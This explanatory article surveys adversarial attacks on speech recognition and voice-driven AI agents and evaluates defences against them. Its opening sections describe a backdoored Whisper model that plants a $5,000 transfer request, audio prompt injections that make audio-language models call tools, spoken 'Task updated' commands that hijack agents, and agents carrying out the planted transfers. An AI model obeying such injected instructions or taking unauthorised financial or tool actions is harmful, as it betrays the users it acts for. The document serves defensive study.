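*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the transcript, though its attack tampers with the speech model and so isn't an adversarial input. The researchers fine-tuned Whisper medium to add a request for a $5,000 transfer whenever it transcribed the actor Judi Dench, while leaving other people's transcripts largely unchanged. The model added the request when transcribing 93% of new recordings of Dench. When the researchers gave some of these transcripts to agents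 in a simulated bank, Claude Haiku made the transfer in 48% of cases, GPT-4o in 57%, Claude Sonnet in 71% and Claude Opus in 82%.

The agents' rates count only transcripts that already contained the request, so they can be multiplied by the share of recordings that produced such transcripts. If the tested transcripts were typical, Opus would make the transfer for about 77% of Dench's recordings (0.93 × 0.82) and Haiku for about 45%. Zorz (2026) explains in *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* that the request seemed to come straight from the user. A perturbation that produced the same sentence would give the agent the same text, but the attacker would first have to make an untampered model produce the whole sentence.

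Some agents process sound directly instead of using a transcript. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, attacked such models with an altered recording that the user asks the assistant to summarise or analyse. The attacker controls the recording but not the user's instructions. The alteration makes the model produce the attacker's text in its reply, including tool calls. To make the attack work for any instruction, the researchers optimised each 15-second recording over 100 user requests and tested it on 100 new ones.

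The table shows how often three models completed the action the attacker wanted.

| Action | Ultravox | Phi-4 Multimodal | Voxtral Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Download a file | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Read the calendar, then email its contents | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The 59% is also the product of three conditional rates. Voxtral Mini called the tools in 63% of attempts, 97% of those calls had the correct syntax, and 96% of the well-formed calls ran with the right details. The model did worse on email mainly because it often asked the user before sending.

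The researchers also sent altered recordings to three commercial agents. The recordings triggered unauthorised tool use in 58% of attempts on Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, 65% on Mistral's Voxtral Mini and 41% on its larger Voxtral Small. These figures cover only recordings that had already worked on a local surrogate model. The surrogates were closely related to the commercial models, and Voxtral Small shares its audio encoder with its surrogate.

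The perturbations imitated the echo of a room and had signal-to-noise ratios of about 29 dB. The baseline for that figure is a version of the original that already has an echo, so the echo doesn't count as noise. A listener who knows the original might notice the echo.

This attack also doesn't have to defeat the wake word or identity stages, because the real user wakes the device and passes any identity check before giving it the altered recording. Even if a speaker model correctly identifies who gave the instruction, the recording may still be unsafe.

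Adversaries can also attack agents without computing anything. *Piggybacking on Perception* overlapped the user's speech with disguised spoken commands, using openings such as "Task updated" to make them sound like new instructions. Across 11 models in a simulated environment, the agents followed the attacker in 49% of attempts on average, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 69%. The attack also reduced how often the agents completed the user's own request, from 76% of cases to 25%. Gemini 3 Pro was among the best at following normal requests, so a model that understands speech better may also pick up more of an attacker's hidden commands.

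### Recorded incidents

The best-known incidents involve audible commands. In January 2017, a San Diego television presenter repeated the words of a child who had supposedly ordered a dollhouse through Alexa. The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017) and Fox News' *TV news report prompts viewers' Amazon Echo devices to order unwanted dollhouses* (2017) reported that viewers' Echoes then tried to order dollhouses too.

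Snopes found no confirmed orders from the broadcast, though it may well have woken some Echoes. Waking a device isn't enough to place an order. Amazon told Snopes that a customer had to ask for a product and then say "yes" before Alexa would buy it, and Snopes found the same in its own tests on two devices.

A few months later, Burger King set off smart speakers on purpose. *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home* (Roberts, 2017) describes a television advertisement in which an employee asked Google what a Whopper burger was, so that viewers' speakers would read out a definition. Within hours, Google stopped its devices from responding. According to AdExchanger, Burger King found a way around the block and set them off again the same night. Roberts concluded that nothing in the law seemed to prevent other companies from trying the same thing. The advertisement was an attack on the chain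 of wake word, identity and transcript, but it was not an adversarial input, since any viewer could hear why the speaker had answered.

Cloned voices have fooled both machines and people. In the BBC's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, a reporter played a cloned voice saying "my voice is my password" to the telephone services of Santander and Halifax, and both accepted it. The accounts were the reporter's own, and Santander's system also recognised the registered phone number, which a thief would have had to spoof.

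In a crime reported in September 2026, criminals used a cloned voice and a fake WhatsApp message to move €95 million out of an Italian bank, according to TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message*. *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the bank's chairman believed the caller was a lawyer. The attack deceived a person and did not require a speech model to accept the voice.

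None of these incidents involved a computed perturbation. The closest equivalents are researchers' attacks on commercial services, such as Microsoft's and Mistral's agents. A criminal's perturbation might also not be recorded as an attack, because the assistant's log would show only an ordinary or misheard request. An investigator would need the original audio, and probably access to the model that processed it, to distinguish the attack from such a request.

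## Defences and how they hold up for each task

A voice assistant's log may never show that an attack took place, so operators have good reason to stop altered sound before it does harm. They can clean the sound, look for signs of tampering, train the model on perturbed speech, or limit the harm a wrong output can cause. Most published defences work well against attackers who don't know about them, but many have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around a known defence, or have never been tested against them.

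### Filters

The simplest defences process the recording before the model receives it. If C is the cleaning step, the system computes f(C(x + δ)) instead of f(x + δ). C may make a perturbation computed for f alone ineffective, but an adaptive attacker computes the perturbation for C and f together.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, compared several defences on a network that recognises the ten spoken digits in Speech Commands. Their adaptive attacks used 100 steps of projected gradient descent. One version could change each sample by at most 0.2% of full scale. The other limited only ‖δ‖, the square root of the perturbation's energy, to 0.253, which is the most the first limit allows over a clip of 16,000 samples (0.002 × √16,000). The table gives the share of clips the network still labelled correctly.

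| Defence | No attack | Adaptive, limit per sample | Adaptive, limit on energy | FakeBob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Low-pass filter | 100% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Median smoothing | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| Diffusion model | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

The filter and the smoothing gave no protection, and three similar methods did no better against the adaptive attacks. A filter has to let speech through, so it also lets through any perturbation in the same frequencies.

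### Neural codecs

A neural codec compresses sound more selectively. Its encoder turns the sound into vectors, and the codec replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A second codebook then approximates whatever the first one missed, a third approximates what is still missing, and so on:

r_(k+1) = r_k − q_k

Here r_k is the remainder before stage k, and q_k is the codebook entry nearest to it. The decoder rebuilds the sound from the sum of the entries.

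Suppose a vector is the single number 7.3, the first codebook contains multiples of 5, and the second contains whole numbers. The codec stores 5 and 2, and drops the remaining 0.3. A perturbation that raises 7.3 to 7.4 has no effect, because the codec still stores 5 and 2. Adding codebooks preserves more of the speech, but also more of the perturbation.

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan tested this on 1,000 audiobook recordings in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (March 2026). The untargeted attack did not account for the codec and could change each sample by at most 0.1% of the recording's peak. The table gives word error rates for the base versions of both models.

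| Cleaning step | Whisper | Wav2Vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no cleaning | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Attack, no cleaning | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Attack, then MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Attack, then Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Attack, then EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Attack, then DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Attack, then Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

The last three, which are neural codecs, removed most of the attack's damage. At very low bitrates, MP3 and Opus helped Whisper but left Wav2Vec 2.0 with more errors than the attack alone caused. A medium number of codebooks often worked best for the neural codecs, because too few damaged the speech and too many let the perturbation through.

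Prescott and colleagues then tried a standard adaptive attack with a limit five times as large. Whisper's error rate behind the neural codecs was only about 7%, lower than under the weaker attack that did not account for them. This is a warning sign, because an attacker who knows about the codec can always ignore it and so should do at least as well as one who doesn't. The adaptive attack failed to find good perturbations because a small change to the sound usually leaves the codebook entries unchanged and so gives no useful gradient.

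A second adaptive attack, which accounted for how the codecs choose their codebook entries, caused substantially more errors at small and medium numbers of codebooks and largely removed the advantage of the medium settings. A developer who had relied on either of the first two attacks would have overestimated the robustness of the setting they chose.

Defences for language models that accept sound have followed a similar course. Sadasivan and colleagues found that compressing audio with EnCodec stopped almost all of their attacks, which had not been designed to survive it. Changing the sample rate by 20% stopped none. Noise reduction at full strength blocked every attack played through a loudspeaker, but 70% of those supplied as files still worked. They warned that attacks adapted to these defences could get around them. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) has since described an attack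 designed to survive compression, and concludes that lossy compression is better seen as a weakness for attackers to exploit than as a defence.

### Rebuilding speech with a diffusion model

The most successful cleaning method in the digit experiment is AudioPure, which uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic speech by removing a little noise at a time. AudioPure first adds noise of its own:

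x′ = √a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · z

Here z is random noise, and a is a number slightly below 1 that falls as the defender adds more steps of noise. The noise drowns out the perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise and fills in what speech normally sounds like.

The defender has to choose how much noise to add without knowing how strong the attack will be. The next table gives accuracy under a weaker, ten-step attack.

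| Largest change per sample | 1 step of noise | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 94% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.4% | 76% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.8% | 27% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| 1.6% | 0% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

One step works best against the quietest perturbations but does not help against the loudest. Ten steps give nearly the same accuracy at every perturbation level because they remove part of the speech along with the perturbation.

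The adaptive attack computed full gradients through the cleaning process. Averaging over many draws of the random noise barely improved the attack, and Wu and colleagues found that extra steps stopped helping after about 70. These results are much better evidence for the defence than a test with an attack that can't get past the cleaning step. Even so, the attacker succeeded on about one clip in six, and the diffusion model adds computing time to every request.

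Cleaning the waveform also worked better than using an image diffusion model to clean the spectrogram. The spectrogram method was slightly more accurate on normal clips, at 99%, but its accuracy fell to 49% under the energy-limited attack.

*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (2023) proposes the same approach for speaker models. According to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a method called WavePurifier extends it to longer speech. The 2026 paper also describes how cleaning meant to recover the words can remove the subtle traces that reveal a cloned voice, which is a problem for voice logins. A bank could run its clone detector on the original call instead, but any perturbation would then reach the detector intact.

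### Denoisers as targets

An attacker can target an ordinary speech denoiser used as a defence against adversarial noise, because the denoiser is itself a neural network. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* describes attacks on four open-source denoisers, with perturbations kept 12 dB below the usual masking thresholds.

Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers listened to results from three of the denoisers. They understood the altered speech reasonably well before denoising but almost none of it afterwards. When asked to tell altered clips from clean ones, they were right 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

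The fourth denoiser seemed more resistant only because the search failed, as it had with the codecs. Its gradients grew so large that the search became unstable.

The attacks needed the denoiser's gradients and the exact recording, and each took about an hour on one graphics card. Perturbations computed for one denoiser had little effect on others, and the researchers tested playback in a room only in simulation. Adding white noise before denoising restored some intelligibility, but only at noise levels that also made the denoiser worse on normal speech. An operator who puts a public denoiser in front of a transcription model therefore gives the attacker a second target.

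### Detecting altered sound

A detector leaves normal recordings unchanged and rejects suspicious ones. Many are based on the assumption that adversarial inputs are fragile. A small change to a normal recording of "yes" rarely alters its label, while the same change may undo an adversarial perturbation.

Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, applied this idea to Alzantot and colleagues' attack on the Speech Commands network. They processed each clip in six ways, including MP3 compression, telephone-style speech coding and filtering, and checked whether the label changed. The best single method, the speech codec Speex, caught 88.5% of the adversarial clips. Flagging a clip when at least two methods changed its label caught 91.2%, and 93.5% of the flagged clips were adversarial.

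Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, added increasing amounts of random noise to each clip until the model's label changed. Adversarial clips usually needed less noise than unaltered ones. A detector that combined the results for several frequency bands caught 93.5% of the attacks, and 91.8% of the clips it flagged were adversarial.

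Those precision figures depend on a test set in which about half the clips were adversarial. In the first study, they imply that the detector flagged about 6% of normal clips. If only one clip in 1,000 were adversarial, the detector would raise about 69 false alarms for every attack it caught. Some of the false alarms would still be useful, because the network had mislabelled most of the normal clips the detector flagged.

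Neither study tested an adaptive attack, and both warned that one might succeed. The attacks the first detector missed had more of their perturbation at low frequencies, where cleaning also damages speech.

Rejecting a clip isn't always safe either, because a machine that discards an altered "stop" keeps moving. Morimoto and colleagues try to recover the original label by attacking the altered input again, to push it back across the boundary it crossed. On images, this recovered the right label for about 91% or more of untargeted attacks. It worked much less well when a targeted attack had pushed the image far into another class. For a one-step attack aimed at the class the model ranked fifth, it recovered only 12 to 17% of the labels.

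### Comparing different numerical precisions

The same speech model can run with its numbers stored at different precisions. Using 16 bits per number instead of 32 saves memory and time, and the rounding rarely changes a normal transcript. In the March 2026 paper *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, one version of Whisper had a word error rate of 2.03% at all three precisions tested. A few models were more sensitive, and the error rate of one rose from 2.9% to 5.8%.

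Targeted perturbations proved more fragile. The simplest form of the defence picks a precision at random for each recording. Even then, the model still produced the attacker's exact sentence between 34% and 88% of the time, depending on the model and attack. With three precisions, the model uses the one the attacker planned for on a third of attempts. An attacker who can try three times therefore has about a 70% chance of hitting it at least once:

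1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%

The success measure also favours the defence. An attack counts as failed when the transcript gets one word of the target wrong, even if the model hasn't recovered what the speaker said.

The detector version runs the model at all three precisions and measures how much the transcripts differ. Its AUC was between 0.75 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. It took 0.08 seconds per recording, compared with 7.36 for noise flooding. DistriBlock, an earlier detector that measures the uncertainty of each token prediction, usually did better, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99, but it needs the model's internal probabilities.

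The adaptive attack defeated the precision detector. Every perturbation produced the exact target sentence at all three precisions, and the detector's AUC fell to 0.47–0.48.

| Detector | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, adaptive attack | Signal-to-noise ratio of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17 to 19 dB |
| DistriBlock | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 15 dB |
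| Precision and uncertainty, combined score | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8 to 10 dB |
| Uncertainty at every precision | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −1 to 4 dB |

These figures are for three models tested on German speech, with the ratio averaged over short frames. The last detector performed no better than chance, but the attacker had to make the perturbation 14 to 19 dB louder to defeat it than to defeat the precision detector. The extra loudness helps the defender if someone is listening to the recording, but much less if a service transcribes uploaded files or calls automatically.

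### Training on perturbed speech

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the sound. The developer looks for parameters θ that minimise

the average over (x, y) of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with the maximum taken over every allowed δ

In practice, the developer approximates the maximum with projected gradient descent, then trains the model to give the correct answer on the perturbed input. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient computations for every perturbed example.

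In the digit experiment, this defence kept 71% accuracy against the adaptive attack and did not reduce accuracy on normal clips. Accuracy fell to 65% under the energy limit, which was not used in training. Against FakeBob, the defence scored 92% to AudioPure's 86%, so neither is best against every attack. For wake words, developers have trained detectors on near-miss phrases, but these include only sounds a person could say.

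Long transcripts are harder to protect, partly because defending them takes more computation. Transcription models are much larger than command classifiers, and their training recordings are longer and more numerous. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* identifies the computation needed to generate perturbations for large datasets as an obstacle to adversarial training.

The search for the most damaging perturbation is also less reliable for transcription than for digit classification. Gradient descent quickly finds one of a digit classifier's nine wrong answers, but it often misses the worst case in transcription, where an attack can add, drop or change words anywhere. Its poor results in the live-speech experiments suggest this. A model trained on the weak perturbations it finds may stay vulnerable to stronger ones.

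A long transcript also gives the model more chances to fail. If training made the model 98% likely to get each word right under attack, and errors were independent, it would get a one-word command right 98% of the time but a whole 20-word sentence right only 67% of the time (0.98^20). Forcing the model to output a chosen sentence is easier to prevent than causing any error at all, because a single wrong word can spoil the chosen sentence.

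In the TransferBreaker tests, an attacker with full access still caused a word error rate of 58% after adversarial training.

### Randomised smoothing

All the results so far depend on the attacks that the researchers tried. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that covers every perturbation up to a certain size, including adaptive ones. The system adds random noise to many copies of the recording, classifies each copy and returns the most common label:

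g(x) = the label k that maximises the probability of f(x + noise) = k

The noise in each sample follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the most common label's true share of the votes is at least p, and p is more than half. Then no perturbation with ‖δ‖ below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. With σ = 0.02 and p = 0.977, the radius R is 0.04.

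The guarantee holds because a small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions overlap so much that a label with a large majority in the old one must keep a majority in the new one.

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, applied randomized smoothing to the twelve-label Speech Commands task. With σ = 0.02, the system labelled 92.1% of clips correctly with a certified radius above zero, and the median radius was 0.064. That median corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 65.9 dB, so the guarantee covers perturbations with up to about one four-millionth of the speech's energy. An attack at 40 dB has about 20 times the amplitude that the median guarantee allows.

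The test probably limited the radius. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the test can establish only that p is at least about 0.9993 at the confidence level used, which gives a maximum radius of 0.02 × Φ⁻¹(0.9993), or about 0.064. The median clip reached this maximum, so its true safe distance may be larger. Accuracy was nearly the same at σ = 0.0025 as at 0.02, so stronger noise might extend the guarantee with little loss of accuracy.

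Too much noise lowers accuracy. Wu and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.5 to the spoken digits, then used a diffusion model to remove it before classification.

| Certified radius | Diffusion model | Classifier trained on noisy clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 39% |
| 0.50 | 35% | 33% |
| 1.00 | 21% | 14% |
| 1.50 | 13% | 3% |

For a one-second clip with a typical amplitude of 10% of full scale, a radius of 0.25 corresponds to about 34 dB, close to the size of real attacks. The guarantee at that radius covers only 40% of clips, while AudioPure kept 84% accuracy against the energy-limited attack of almost the same size. But the certified version used much more noise and a quicker cleaning step, so the two figures come from different systems. Even for a single system, the true worst-case accuracy lies somewhere between the guaranteed accuracy and the accuracy measured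 under a tested attack.

The radii from the two studies aren't directly comparable. Park and colleagues point out that making a recording twice as loud doubles its norm, so a fixed radius allows a perturbation only half as strong relative to the speech. They scaled every clip to the same typical amplitude. A guarantee for noise added to the mel features does not directly apply to changes to the waveform. Park and colleagues recommend reporting where the noise was added, how the recordings were scaled and what happened to the signal afterwards.

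Smoothing suits the other tasks less well, though it still seems usable with the usual embedding-based speaker systems, since the formula above needs only a count of labels, and "accept" and "reject" can serve as the two labels. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) considers these systems a poor fit because they return a label without a probability, and uses an ordinary classifier for speakers instead. It matters more in practice that the speaker model can cope with the added noise, as Joshi, Villalba and colleagues explain in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021). They fine-tuned their model for this and found that smoothing also helped against attacks that limit the change to each audio sample, which its guarantee doesn't cover.

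When a system transcribes noisy copies of a long sentence, it may produce many slightly different texts, none of which has a majority. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) adapts randomized smoothing to such sequences.

Park and colleagues' procedure ran the model 10,100 times per clip. A wake-word detector that makes 100 decisions a second would need about a million runs every second, which is unrealistic for a small device.

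### Limits outside the model

Some protections work even when an attacker fools the model. Banks such as Wells Fargo require other proof of identity alongside the voice. That second check should be harder to forge than a phone number, which attackers can spoof.

Spoken confirmation gives an owner who is present a chance to object, as when Alexa asks for a "yes" before a purchase. It offers less protection in an empty room, because one recording can contain the command, a pause and the "yes". Requiring confirmation on the owner's phone would prevent this. Voxtral Mini was also harder to exploit when it asked before sending an email.

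Query limits, such as Jingdong's daily cap, slow attacks that learn from a system's answers. Withholding scores also denies the attacker useful information. Neither measure stops an attacker who prepares the sound entirely on surrogate models, as in QFA2SR.

Checking that a live person is speaking mainly helps against recordings and clones. A system can ask the caller to repeat random words, which rules out a stored recording but not a cloning program that can produce any phrase quickly. A detector for synthetic speech may miss an adversarial recording that began as genuine human speech. Looking for signs of a loudspeaker could protect a smart speaker, but it won't catch a caller who feeds a file straight into the telephone line. These checks can also raise false alarms. The detector built from the 2025 playback dataset flagged about a fifth of genuine YouTube clips.

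### Which tasks are easiest to protect

| Task | Best evidence for a defence in the model | Most useful protection outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Command classification | 84% accuracy under an adaptive attack, plus guarantees for small perturbations | A physical switch for anything dangerous |
| Wake-word detection | Fewer false wakes on near-miss phrases, with no test on computed perturbations | A second check in the cloud, for false wakes only |
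| Speaker recognition | Detection of played-back attacks, with no adaptive test | Other proof of identity |
| Transcription | Adversarial training, with a word error rate of 58% when the attacker has full access | Confirmation before an assistant acts on the text |

Command classifiers have the strongest defences inside the model. They process short clips and have few labels, so researchers can practically test defences with strong adaptive attacks and compute guarantees. AudioPure would still require a lot of computation for a cheap device, and the tests used audio files rather than sound played in a room.

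Speaker recognition is the easiest task to protect with checks outside the speech system. A bank already has other ways to identify a customer, so it can treat a voice match as one piece of evidence. A smart speaker has fewer alternatives unless it asks for a code or sends a request to the owner's phone.

Transcription is difficult to protect with defences inside the model, particularly against attackers who only want to ruin the text. Asking the user to confirm can stop an assistant from acting on a planted sentence, but it can't restore words missing from a meeting transcript. An operator who needs a reliable record has to keep the audio and have a person check the important passages.

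Suppressing a wake word may be the hardest attack to counter. The detector has to be small, any computationally heavy cleaning of the audio would have to run all day, and defences in the cloud can't help because the request never reaches them. The owner can repeat the phrase, turn down the music or press a button, but the button is little help to someone who relies on the voice assistant because they can't reach it.
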